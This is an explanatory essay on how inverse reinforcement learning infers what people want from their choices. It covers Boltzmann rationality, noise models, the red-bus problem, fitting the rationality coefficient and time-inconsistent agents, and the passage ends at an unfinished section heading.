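# How models of human choice in inverse reinforcement learning treat choices as evidence of desire

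## From a choice to a desire, and from a desire to a value

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an area of machine learning in which a program infers what an agent, usually a person, wants from what the agent does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its first formal treatment in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a goal as a numerical reward, and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much of it as possible. IRL is called "inverse" because it infers the reward from behaviour.

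Inferring a desire from a choice requires an assumption about how desires lead to actions. People misread labels, forget things and give in to temptation, so the same act can come from quite different desires. Depending on the assumption, a choice may be strong evidence of a desire, weak evidence, or even evidence against it. Philosophers have an account of when an appearance supports a conclusion and when it stops doing so, and it is an open question whether that account could lead to better models of human choice.

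### The set-up

Reinforcement learning and IRL both describe the world as a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. A reward function *R* assigns a number, *R(s, a)*, to taking action *a* in state *s*. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. For a woman driving to work, the state might be the junction she has reached and the traffic around it, the actions are the turns she can take, and the reward function might subtract one point for every minute and two for every toll.

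The value of a policy from a starting state is the total reward that it brings on average, with later rewards counting for less:

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and an optimal policy maximizes this sum. Reinforcement learning derives π from *R*, while IRL infers *R* from π or from a sample of the actions that π produced.

An engineer who only wants a machine to do what the driver did can use imitation learning, which is easier than inferring her reward function. It fits a rule to recorded pairs of states and actions and assumes nothing about goals. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's argument for inferring the reward instead, which is that the reward function defines a task better than the policy does. The driver's policy is a long list of turns at particular junctions, so it doesn't help at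 a junction where nobody recorded her. Her reward function is two numbers, which a program can use to compute a sensible route through a city she has never visited.

The engineer could also write the reward function by hand. This is easy for chess, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where nobody knows what numbers to write down. The largest published use of IRL they know of is in Google Maps. Engineers used a 360-million-parameter model to estimate travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

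Economists have a parallel method, dynamic discrete choice, which they use to predict behaviour under untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that predicted what Danish car owners would do under other tax rates by first estimating what they wanted, since a copy of their past behaviour would not have been enough.

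The importance of inferring the true reward depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a false account of a demonstrator's intentions is acceptable if the aim is to imitate the demonstrator and the account helps with that, but not if the aim is to find out what a person wants. Better routes on Google Maps are good evidence that the estimated rewards are useful, but weaker evidence that travellers want what the estimate implies.

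### How a choice becomes evidence

Suppose an observer sees a person take action *a* in state *s*. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the person's reward function is *R*:

P(R | a, s) = P(a | s, R) × P(R) / P(a | s)

*P(R)* is the prior, the probability that the observer gave to *R* beforehand. *P(a | s, R)* is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward function *R* would do *a* in that state. The denominator is the same for every *R*, so it drops out when the observer compares two hypotheses:

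P(R₁ | a, s) / P(R₂ | a, s) = [ P(a | s, R₁) / P(a | s, R₂) ] × [ P(R₁) / P(R₂) ]

The action appears on the right-hand side only in the first bracket, the ratio of the likelihoods. The logarithm of that ratio is the weight of evidence from the choice for *R₁* over *R₂*. A weight of zero means the choice is no evidence either way, and a negative weight means it favours *R₂*.

These likelihoods come from an assumption about how a person with given wants would choose, and cannot be found by studying the action alone. Skalse and Abate call this assumption a behavioural model, and it is also called a human model. A human model is in this sense a theory of evidence, because it determines how far each choice the person might make supports each hypothesis about what the person wants.

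Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado cream. Suppose an observer considers only two hypotheses, that Sam likes wasabi and dislikes avocado, or the reverse. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that Sam eats a paste nine times in ten if she thinks it is the one she likes and one time in ten if she thinks it is the other. The observer sees her eat the wasabi.

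| Assumed chance that Sam mistakes the paste for avocado | Probability of eating it if she likes wasabi | Probability of eating it if she likes avocado | Weight of evidence for liking wasabi (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +2.2 |
| ¼ | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.85 |
| ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.2 |

The rows differ only in the human model. Sam, the spoon and the paste are the same in each. Depending on the model, Sam's choice can be anything from good evidence that she likes wasabi to equally good evidence that she does not.

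Ng and Russell's original human model assumed that the person behaves optimally. Under that assumption, a reward function has zero likelihood if it makes any observed action a mistake, so a single mistake by the person rules out their true reward function. Most later work instead assumes some form of noisy optimality, usually the Boltzmann rule, under which the person is more likely to choose better options but may still choose worse ones.

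In much of machine learning, the noise stands for the person's errors. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always chooses optimally, and her choices look random only because she can see things that the observer cannot. Both interpretations use the same formula for the probabilities, so an odd choice supports the same inference under either, though only the first treats it as a mistake.

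Even with a correct human model, an observer may be unable to tell which reward function a person has. Doubling the driver's penalties to two points per minute and four per toll would not change her optimal route. An observer who assumes optimality therefore gets a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between a reward function and its double, however long he watches. The problem is worse with a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy and proposes choosing, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. In Bayesian terms, this rule acts as a prior, because it chooses between hypotheses that explain the behaviour equally well.

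### Desire and value

In IRL, the reward function represents what a person wants, which is a fact about their mind. When an engineer gives a machine the same function to maximise, the function is treated as a statement of what is worth bringing about. This requires two inferences, the first from the person's choice to their desire and the second from that desire to what is good, or at least good for the person. Using the word "reward" in both cases hides the second inference.

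Either step can fail while the other holds. Sam wanted avocado, which would have done her no harm, so the observer's only mistake is to conclude from her choice that she wanted wasabi. The step from desire to value fails for a girl with an undiagnosed peanut allergy who asks for peanut butter. She knows what is in the jar and loves the taste, so her choice is excellent evidence of her desire, but the peanut butter is bad for her. More observation, or a more accurate model of how she chooses, would only raise the probability a program assigns to her wanting it.

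A human model that allows for false beliefs could explain only part of the girl's case. She has a false belief too, that peanut butter is harmless, and one could argue that she "really" wants a snack that won't make her ill. But she may well still want the taste after the diagnosis, when she knows that eating peanut butter will set off her allergy.

Decision theory is little help in getting from a desire to a value. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, sets conditions on how preferences fit together but not on which preferences are acceptable. They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is a product of what someone values and a poor proxy for it. Whether a desire is still some evidence of value depends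 on what a desire is, and philosophers disagree about that.

In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen made a related complaint about his own discipline. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he objects that economists give a person a single preference ordering and assume that it reflects his interests, represents his welfare, sums up his idea of what should be done and describes his actual choices. Sen adds that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". The same objection applies to the reward function in IRL whenever its users take it to represent more than one of these things.

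### Revealed preference

The economists Sen had in mind worked in the tradition of revealed preference, which began with Paul Samuelson's 1938 paper. Utility looked unmeasurable, so Samuelson wanted to derive the theory of consumer demand from observable choices alone. In Beck's account, the programme instead led back to utility. Later economists showed that a utility function can always represent consistent choices, and they showed how to construct one from a finite set of choice data. IRL does something close to this, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count it among the tradition's successors.

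Beck distinguishes this research programme from two claims often made alongside it: that economics should use only choices as evidence, and that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choices. On the second view, there is no step from choice to desire, because there is no separate desire to infer. This view is the limiting case of a human model, in which choosing *x* over *y* is, by definition, certain if the person prefers *x* and impossible if they prefer *y*.

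If a preference is just a choice, an observer does not have to infer one from the other and so cannot get the inference wrong. Beck argues that this safety is worth little if the resulting "preferences" are no good for prediction and explanation. An observer who credits Sam with a preference for wasabi will probably mispredict her next meal. And a preference that is identical with a choice cannot explain the choice, since nothing causes itself.

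According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Sen objects that if behaviour "reveals" a preference, there must be some inner state for it to reveal. Whether the behaviour expresses or conceals that state is then an empirical question. The abstract of *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. His joining shows, trivially, that he would rather riot than not, but it doesn't show that he wants a change of government, since he may only have thought it dangerous not to join.

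An observer can't always judge whether choices are consistent without knowing the motive. In an example of Sen's in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, a guest declines the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. She has chosen nothing over an apple, and then an apple over nothing, which breaks the usual consistency condition. But her choices are consistent to anyone who knows that she declined the last apple to be polite.

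### Defeasible evidence

A choice can be a good reason to ascribe a desire, but later information can take that support away. Philosophers call such reasons defeasible, and the information that takes away their support a defeater. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives the example of a wall that looks grey. It is reasonable to believe the wall is grey until one learns that it is white and the light is dim.

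Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, distinguishes two kinds of defeater. Let *P* be a defeasible reason for believing *Q*. A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying *Q*. An undercutting defeater is a reason for doubting the connection between *P* and *Q*, that is, for doubting that *P* would be true only if *Q* were. Suppose an object looks red. If a reliable friend who painted it says that it is white, her report is a rebutting defeater. If one learns instead that red lamps are shining on it, that is an undercutting defeater. The lamps are no reason to think that the object is some other colour, since red objects look red in red light too, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think that it is red.

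Pollock does not define defeaters by probabilities, but they can be put in those terms fairly naturally. Under red lamps the object would look red whatever its colour, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 and the weight of evidence to about zero, as in the third row of Sam's table. In the second row, the support is weaker but still present. Pollock likewise allows that a defeater too weak to defeat an inference may still reduce the strength of its conclusion.

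The last row is harder to fit to Pollock's definitions. The fact that Sam mistook the paste for avocado is not by itself a reason to think that she dislikes wasabi, so by his definition it is an undercutting defeater. But combined with the fact that she ate the paste, it supports the opposite conclusion, as a rebutting defeater would. Pollock holds that there are only these two kinds of defeater, so he would presumably treat the case as an undercutting defeater together with a new argument from the same choice.

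The two frameworks also disagree about combining evidence. Pollock denies that two separate arguments for a conclusion can justify it more than either does alone. Under Bayes' rule, the weights of independent pieces of evidence add up, so a hundred choices like the one in the second row would have a total weight of 85, enough for near certainty. That sum assumes that each choice has an independent one-in-four chance of error. If Sam is eating from one jar, and there is a one-in-four chance that she has been wrong about that jar all along, the total weight can never exceed log 3, or about 1.1, however many spoonfuls the observer counts.

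## The Boltzmann rule: every choice counts, and by the same measure

Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state it for a person who picks an option *c* from a set of options *C*:

P(c | R, C) = exp(βR(c)) / Σ exp(βR(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ in *C*, and the constant β is the rationality coefficient. When β is zero, every option is equally likely whatever the person wants, so a choice is no evidence of their desires. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing anything but the best option falls to zero, and the model approaches Ng and Russell's assumption of optimal behaviour.

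Jeon and colleagues apply the rule to many acts that few people would call choices. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that carrying on had a lower reward than stopping. They treat a push on the robot's arm and a spoken instruction the same way. In each case the observer needs a list of what else the person could have done. This list is often a guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

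With only two options, *a* and *b*, the rule simplifies to

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(a) − R(b)]))

The person picks *a* 50 per cent of the time when β times the difference in reward is 0, 73 per cent when it is 1, and 88 per cent when it is 2.

Suppose that *a* is better than *b* by *d* under one hypothesis and worse by *d* under its rival. If the person chooses *a*, the likelihood is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)) under the first hypothesis and 1/(1 + e^(βd)) under the second. Their ratio is e^(βd), and the weight of evidence from one choice is the natural logarithm of that ratio, βd. The weights of independent choices add, so *n* choices of *a* have a weight of nβd.

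### Ten cigarettes

A woman says she wants to quit smoking. On each of the next ten evenings a friend offers her a cigarette, and she smokes it. An observer considers two hypotheses, that she prefers smoking to abstaining by *d* and that she prefers abstaining by the same amount. If βd = 1, the probability that she smokes on any one evening is 0.73 if she prefers smoking and 0.27 if she prefers abstaining.

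The probability of ten cigarettes in a row is about 4 in 100 if she wants to smoke and 2 in a million if she wants to abstain. The ratio is e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. Even if the observer believed her at first and gave odds of 100 to 1 that she wanted to abstain, he would end with odds of about 220 to 1 that she wants to smoke.

A 27 per cent chance of lapsing on a given evening is believable for someone who is trying to quit. The extreme result comes from multiplying the chances for all ten evenings together, which treats the lapses as independent. If a single cause, like Sam's mistake about her jar, produced all ten lapses, the total weight would be only 1 and the odds less than 3 to 1.

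Refusals count equally, with the opposite sign, so seven cigarettes and three refusals would have a net weight of 4. The observer can also add her statement that she wants to quit, because Jeon and colleagues treat an utterance as a choice among the things a person might have said. If he gives her words the same β as her smoking, they have a weight of 1, against 10 for ten cigarettes. He would have to give her words a β ten times as large to cancel the cigarettes, and the rule does not determine whether he should.

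The cigarettes are weaker evidence about how much she wants to smoke. Someone indifferent would smoke half the time, and someone with the strongest desire would smoke almost every time. So each cigarette favours the strongest desire over indifference by a factor of at most 2, a weight of 0.69.

### Three derivations

There are several ways to arrive at the Boltzmann rule, and they disagree about what the noise is.

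Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose an observer knows only that a person falls short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many patterns of choice fit this. Jeon and colleagues select the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the average allows and so adds no further assumption. This is always the Boltzmann rule, with a smaller β for a larger ε.

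For example, suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 0, and a person falls short of the best by 1 on average. Someone who always takes the 9 fits this description, as does someone who takes the 10 nine times in ten and the 0 otherwise. The first is perhaps closest to what Simon had in mind. The maximum-entropy pattern is to take the 10 about 52 per cent of the time, the 9 about 42 per cent and the 0 about 6 per cent. The noise in this pattern represents the observer's ignorance of how the person falls short, so the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way.

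Ortega and Braun give a related derivation, which *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises. Their agent begins indifferent between its actions and has limited energy for finding out which ones are good. If it uses that energy optimally, it chooses by the Boltzmann rule, and β reflects how much energy it has. On this account the noise is sensible, because thinking harder would take more energy.

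In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed what is now called Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever else is on offer. A diner who picks soup twice as often as salad should still do so when the kitchen adds pasta to the menu. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that the axiom implies each option has a positive number *v*, and that the probability of choosing an option is its *v* divided by the sum of the *v*s of all the options. Setting *v* equal to exp(βR) gives the Boltzmann rule.

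Luce's axiom does not specify where the noise comes from. The exponential is also a separate assumption. If someone's choices satisfy the axiom, the numbers *v* exist, and anyone can take their logarithms and call the results rewards, but the axiom does not establish that those logarithms measure what the person wants.

The remaining derivation adds noise to the comparison between options. In a random-utility model, each option c has a total utility R(c) + X(c), where *X* is random, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed noise. The Boltzmann rule results if the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential. In this distribution, the probability that *X* is below *x* is exp(−e^(−βx)).

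To see why, fix the total utility of option *c* at *u*. Multiplying the density of that total by the probability that all the other totals are below *u* gives

β exp(βR(c)) × e^(−βu) × exp(−S e^(−βu))

where *S* is the sum of exp(βR(c′)) over all the options. Integrating over every possible *u* leaves exp(βR(c))/S, which is the Boltzmann rule.

The noise in Thurstone's model is variation in how the options strike the person from one moment to the next. On the economists' reading, the smoker had a reason each evening that the observer could not see, and each evening's reason was unrelated to the others.

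Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, found that when people choose between pairs of options, noise distributions other than the Gumbel also satisfy Luce's axiom exactly, and Thurstone's normal noise gives almost the same predictions. Once people also choose among three options, only the Gumbel distribution satisfies the axiom. An observer who has only pairwise comparisons is therefore unlikely to be able to tell what kind of noise produced them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that random-utility models are common in marketing research, and offer them as a plausible alternative to the Boltzmann rule.

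Yellott also found a weaker condition that singles out the Gumbel distribution among models of Thurstone's type. When someone chooses between coffee, tea and milk, the chance that they choose coffee should be the same whether they are offered one serving of each drink or *k* identical servings of each. This condition is hard to object to, and the Boltzmann rule satisfies it.

### Red buses and blue buses

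The rule gives odd results when only one of the options has copies. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) attributes the standard example to the economist Daniel McFadden, and Betancourt works through it in *Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026). Commuters choose between driving and a blue bus, with odds of *r* to 1 in favour of driving. The bus company then adds a second bus that is identical except that it is red. Luce's axiom requires the odds of driving against taking either particular bus to stay at *r* to 1, so the probability of driving falls from r/(r + 1) to r/(r + 2). If half the commuters drove before, only a third drive now. The new bus's colour gives drivers no reason to switch, though Betancourt allows that the fall could be right if the extra bus shortened the wait or added seats.

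In IRL the same mistake affects the inferred desire. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between car and bus, ignores the colour of the bus, and drives half the time. An observer who counts the car and two colours of bus as three options expects an indifferent person to drive a third of the time. Because she drives more often than that, he concludes that she prefers the car and that β times the difference in reward is log 2, or 0.69. With ten colours of bus, the figure would be log 10, or 2.3.

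Duplicates also change the weight of a single choice. The table compares the hypothesis that the car is better than a bus by 1 with the hypothesis that it is worse by 1, with β = 1.

| Identical buses on the observer's list | Weight of driving, as evidence for preferring the car | Weight of taking one of the buses, as evidence for preferring the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
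| 10 | 1.80 | 0.20 |

If the commuter ignores colour, the first row is correct however many buses there are.

This problem arises all the time in programs that learn from demonstrations, because their options are whole routes or movements, and most of these have countless near-copies. Bobu and colleagues tested the effect on people in an online study. One group chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and an equally long path to the right, and 47.5 per cent went left. A second group had the same two paths and two more on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, but 41 per cent did.

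Bobu and colleagues propose a correction called LESS, which divides each path's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar paths there are. LESS predicted 47.5 per cent, which was not statistically significantly different from the observed 41 per cent. The second group had only 37 people, so the result is fairly weak support for LESS, though it is enough to count against the plain rule in this task.

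Their analysis of inference agrees with the table. An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible paths and too much from one that resembles few. In simulations, each model inferred the reward better when the simulated people chose according to that model. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In two of the three tasks, LESS gave more consistent inferences from one person's demonstration than the Boltzmann rule did when the program considered different sets of alternative movements. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. They attribute this consistency, which is not evidence of accuracy, to the few demonstrations in sparse regions that dominate the inference.

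### What the rule assumes about people

For any positive β, the rule makes a better option more likely to be chosen than a worse one, so people choosing between two options can make mistakes but cannot be wrong more often than right. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known counterexample. Psychologists describe Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second answer, which cannot be more probable than the first. An observer who applied the rule to those answers would have to conclude that most people prefer the wrong answer.

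The rule also makes serious errors rare. When β is 1, a person makes an error that lowers reward by 1 about 27 per cent of the time, and an error that lowers it by 5 less than 1 per cent of the time. This is plausible when people take more care over important decisions, but less plausible when the cause of the error has nothing to do with the stakes. Horter and colleagues mention doctors who hold on to a first diagnosis of asthma and discount later signs of heart failure. This mistake is far more serious than most, but its seriousness can't deter the doctor because she doesn't know she is making it.

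Under the Boltzmann rule, errors on different occasions share no cause, as the smoker's case showed. The observer usually also keeps β constant, so a person's first choice counts as much as their hundredth. This poorly fits someone who is still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann noise represents an inability to optimise and is not by itself a model of learning or exploration. The paper therefore also assumes that the learner's estimate of the reward approaches the truth over time.

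Finally, no choice counts against wanting the thing chosen. Raising the reward of the chosen option, with the other rewards fixed, always makes the choice more probable. So no positive β can reproduce the last row of Sam's table, where eating the wasabi counted against liking it. A small β can bring the weight of a choice arbitrarily close to zero, which is the closest the rule comes to an undercutting defeater. But it equally weakens the evidence from every other choice under the same β.

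### Strong desires and steady choosers

An observer who assumes optimal behaviour cannot tell a reward function from one with every reward doubled. The Boltzmann rule does not solve this problem, because although larger rewards make a person's choices more consistent, so does a larger β. The formula contains β and *R* only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged.

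Suppose the woman smokes on 73 per cent of evenings over a very long period. The observer can conclude that β*d* is 1. She might have a mild preference for smoking (*d* = 1) and act on it fairly steadily (β = 1), or she might have a preference ten times as strong and be ten times as erratic. Watching her for longer would not show which. If her brother smokes on 88 per cent of evenings, his β*d* is 2, and he may want cigarettes twice as much as she does, or he may want them equally and be twice as consistent.

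People who fit choice models deal with this by convention. In *Logit with multiple alternatives*, Bierlaire tells students that the scale of the noise must be normalised, and sets it to 1. The convention doesn't harm predictions, but the size of an estimated reward depends partly on it. We can still infer the ratio between two values of β from choices if the same person has the same wants in both settings, because the unknown scale of the reward cancels out.

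### Fitting β to the kind of feedback

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observed that earlier papers often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one value for every kind of feedback. They tested whether measuring β would make a difference.

Most of Ghosal and colleagues' experiments used a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, with a reward for each of four colours and a goal in one corner. Simulated people gave feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or stopping a robot partway along its route. The researchers first gave each simulated person four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and found the β that made this feedback most probable. They then collected five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward function and inferred it using the fitted β, a default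 of 1, and the true β. Every reward function, written as a list of four numbers, had length 1, which fixes the scale that choices alone can't determine.

They scored each inference by its regret, the share of the achievable reward that a robot loses by pursuing the inferred goal instead of the true one. A score of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the robot does no better than chance. The fitted β did about as well as the true β. It did much better than the default β of 1 when the simulated people were very noisy, which is when the default is too high. Setting β too low did much less harm than setting it too high.

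Suppose the smoker wants to abstain but is so erratic that βd is only 0.1, so she smokes on about 47 per cent of evenings. A run of several cigarettes is then unremarkable, but an observer who sets βd to 1 gives each one ten times its proper weight and soon becomes confident of the wrong answer. If he instead sets βd to 0.1 when it is really 1, he still draws the right conclusion but needs ten times as many evenings to be equally sure. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

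They also claim that if the person is optimal, the true reward function is always among those that fit best, whatever β the observer assumes. This claim is too strong, because their proof drops the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, which also depends on the reward. A reward function that favored the chosen option by a wider margin would fit the same choice better.

Underestimating β did make the inferred rewards less accurate when Ghosal and colleagues compared them with the true ones, instead of measuring how well a robot would do with them. So their advice to err on the low side is sound for an engineer who needs a robot to behave well, but less so for someone who wants to know how much a person cares about each thing.

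Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who do not follow the Boltzmann rule. Some were short-sighted, some fixed on the most intense moment of an experience, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. For the first two biases, a fitted β gave lower regret than the default β. For simulated people with both of these biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the rule with a fitted β can approximate many systematic biases.

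It did not help with optimism or pessimism, however. When either bias was strong, no reward function could reproduce the simulated people's behaviour under the rule. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, the rule fitted their behaviour well, but about equally well under every reward function, so the data could not be used to identify the right one.

A fitted β probably helps with bias mainly because it is lower, which makes the observer less confident. In a test with short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought its results closer to those of the fitted β. A lower β protects against overconfidence, but the observer still doesn't know which mistakes the person tends to make. If someone always gives in to the same temptation, the observer will still conclude, after seeing enough of their choices, that they want to.

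Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Participants gave demonstrations under time pressure, using controls that kept the marker sliding, and made comparisons without time pressure. Fitting β improved the inferences from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), a choice that also depends on β. In simulations, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback from a highly rational person, but comparisons were more informative from an erratic one, because the program can choose a useful pair of options to compare.

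The experimenters could measure β because they had assigned participants the reward functions to pursue. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that β may be hard to measure in other settings. An experimenter who can ask someone to collect points on blue tiles still can't set how much the smoker wants to quit.

Later work has moved away from a single β for each kind of feedback. Lindner (2023), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argued that a constant noise model is too simple, because how people give feedback depends on the person and the setting, and changes as they learn or tire. Horter and colleagues describe methods that estimate a separate β for each annotator or adjust it to the question's difficulty, and their own method sets it separately for each answer. But *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* still uses the plain rule as one of its two models of how a learner eventually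 behaves.

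## Models that name the error: false belief, temptation and forgetting

The Boltzmann rule treats every mistake as random noise, so ten lapses in a row look like a preference. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) argue that people's mistakes are more systematic. They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what the person values. They therefore include two kinds of mistake in the human model, false beliefs and time inconsistency (the tendency to make plans and later abandon them), and infer these from behaviour along with what the person wants.

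### Plans that come apart

Hyperbolic discounting, a prominent model of time inconsistency, multiplies the value of a reward *d* days away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger *k* means steeper discounting. With *k* = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so a person offered $100 now will take it. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

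The standard set-up's exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because each extra day's wait multiplies a reward's value by the same γ, however far off the reward is. It is the only form of discounting that never produces such a reversal.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a customer deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one time step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home.

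What she does depends on whether she expects this. A naive agent assumes her later self will value things as she does now, so she joins the gym and never exercises. A sophisticated agent predicts her later choices correctly and doesn't join. The two agents want the same things and discount the future equally steeply. An observer who didn't know about discounting would probably think the first had wasted her money by accident and the second had no interest in getting fit.

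### Doughnuts on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues put agents of both types on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice, who is naive, sets off on the shortest route to the café, but it passes the second doughnut branch, and she goes in and eats doughnuts. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar tastes, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids that branch.

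In their model, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting up close but poor overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doughnuts give a reward of 10 on arrival and −5 a step later, the café gives 7 and then another 7, *k* = 1, and walking carries no penalty.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value one step from the second branch |
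|---|---|---|---|
| First doughnut branch | 4 | 1.17 | – |
| Second doughnut branch | 5 | 0.95 | 3.33 |
| Café, direct route | 8 | 1.48 | 2.57 |
| Café, longer route | 10 | 1.22 | – |

Alice starts for the café because the direct route has the highest value. One step from the second branch, the doughnuts are worth more to her than the café. Beth foresees this change in herself, so she values the direct route at 0.95, the value of the doughnuts. The longer route, at 1.22, is the best plan she can carry out.

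Now suppose an observer who uses the Boltzmann rule sees only Alice's path. It is a poor path whatever she wants, since the first doughnut branch was nearer. Either she wanted doughnuts and walked slightly too far, or she wanted the café and gave up the better meal. The rule makes large mistakes less likely than small ones, so the observer will usually favour the first explanation.

In Evans and colleagues' model, the same path implies that Alice is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, because she headed for it, but not by much, because she gave in to the doughnuts. Beth's detour likewise puts upper and lower limits on her preference for the café. If it were worth little to her, she would have gone straight for doughnuts, and if it were worth a great deal, she could have walked past them without giving in.

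Suppose the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, and an observer is unsure whether she knew. If she was confident that it was open, her path is evidence that she likes noodles and settled for the café. If she thought it was closed, she was equally likely to take that path whether or not she likes noodles, so it isn't evidence either way.

In the last example, the observer sees one person eat doughnuts on two trips and take Beth's detour to the café on a third. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model that allows time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59, with a margin of 0.05, that she prefers the café. Starting from even odds, that is a weight of evidence of only about 0.36 in natural log odds, but it favors the café even though she chose doughnuts more often.

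### What people infer from the same paths

Evans and colleagues tested whether these inferences are plausible by asking people to make them. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw Alice's path or Beth's, after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting a change or enjoying a long walk.

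The second experiment left out the earlier trips and the assurance about what the walker knew. Thirty-one people wrote explanations of Alice's path, and 40 wrote explanations of Beth's. One participant suggested that the walker hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop. The researchers sorted the explanations into temptation, false belief, plain preference and "other", with few in the last category. The participants and the model agreed on the three leading explanations, and false belief and preference scored higher than temptation. Temptation did worse because it explains these paths only if the rewards fall within a narrow range. In this model, the more exactly a person's wants must fit an excuse, the less probable that excuse is.

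In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54 per cent of them, with a margin of 7 points, said that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59 per cent, but the model's figure is the probability that the walker prefers the café, not a share of people. If everyone had shared the model's view and named the likelier answer, all 50 would have said the café. The margin also includes an even split. The result is still good evidence that people don't just assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one, since about half of them named a different one.

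Alice is invented and has no real tastes, so agreement with people does not show that the model is right. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement and for tests in more realistic settings.

### A list of excuses

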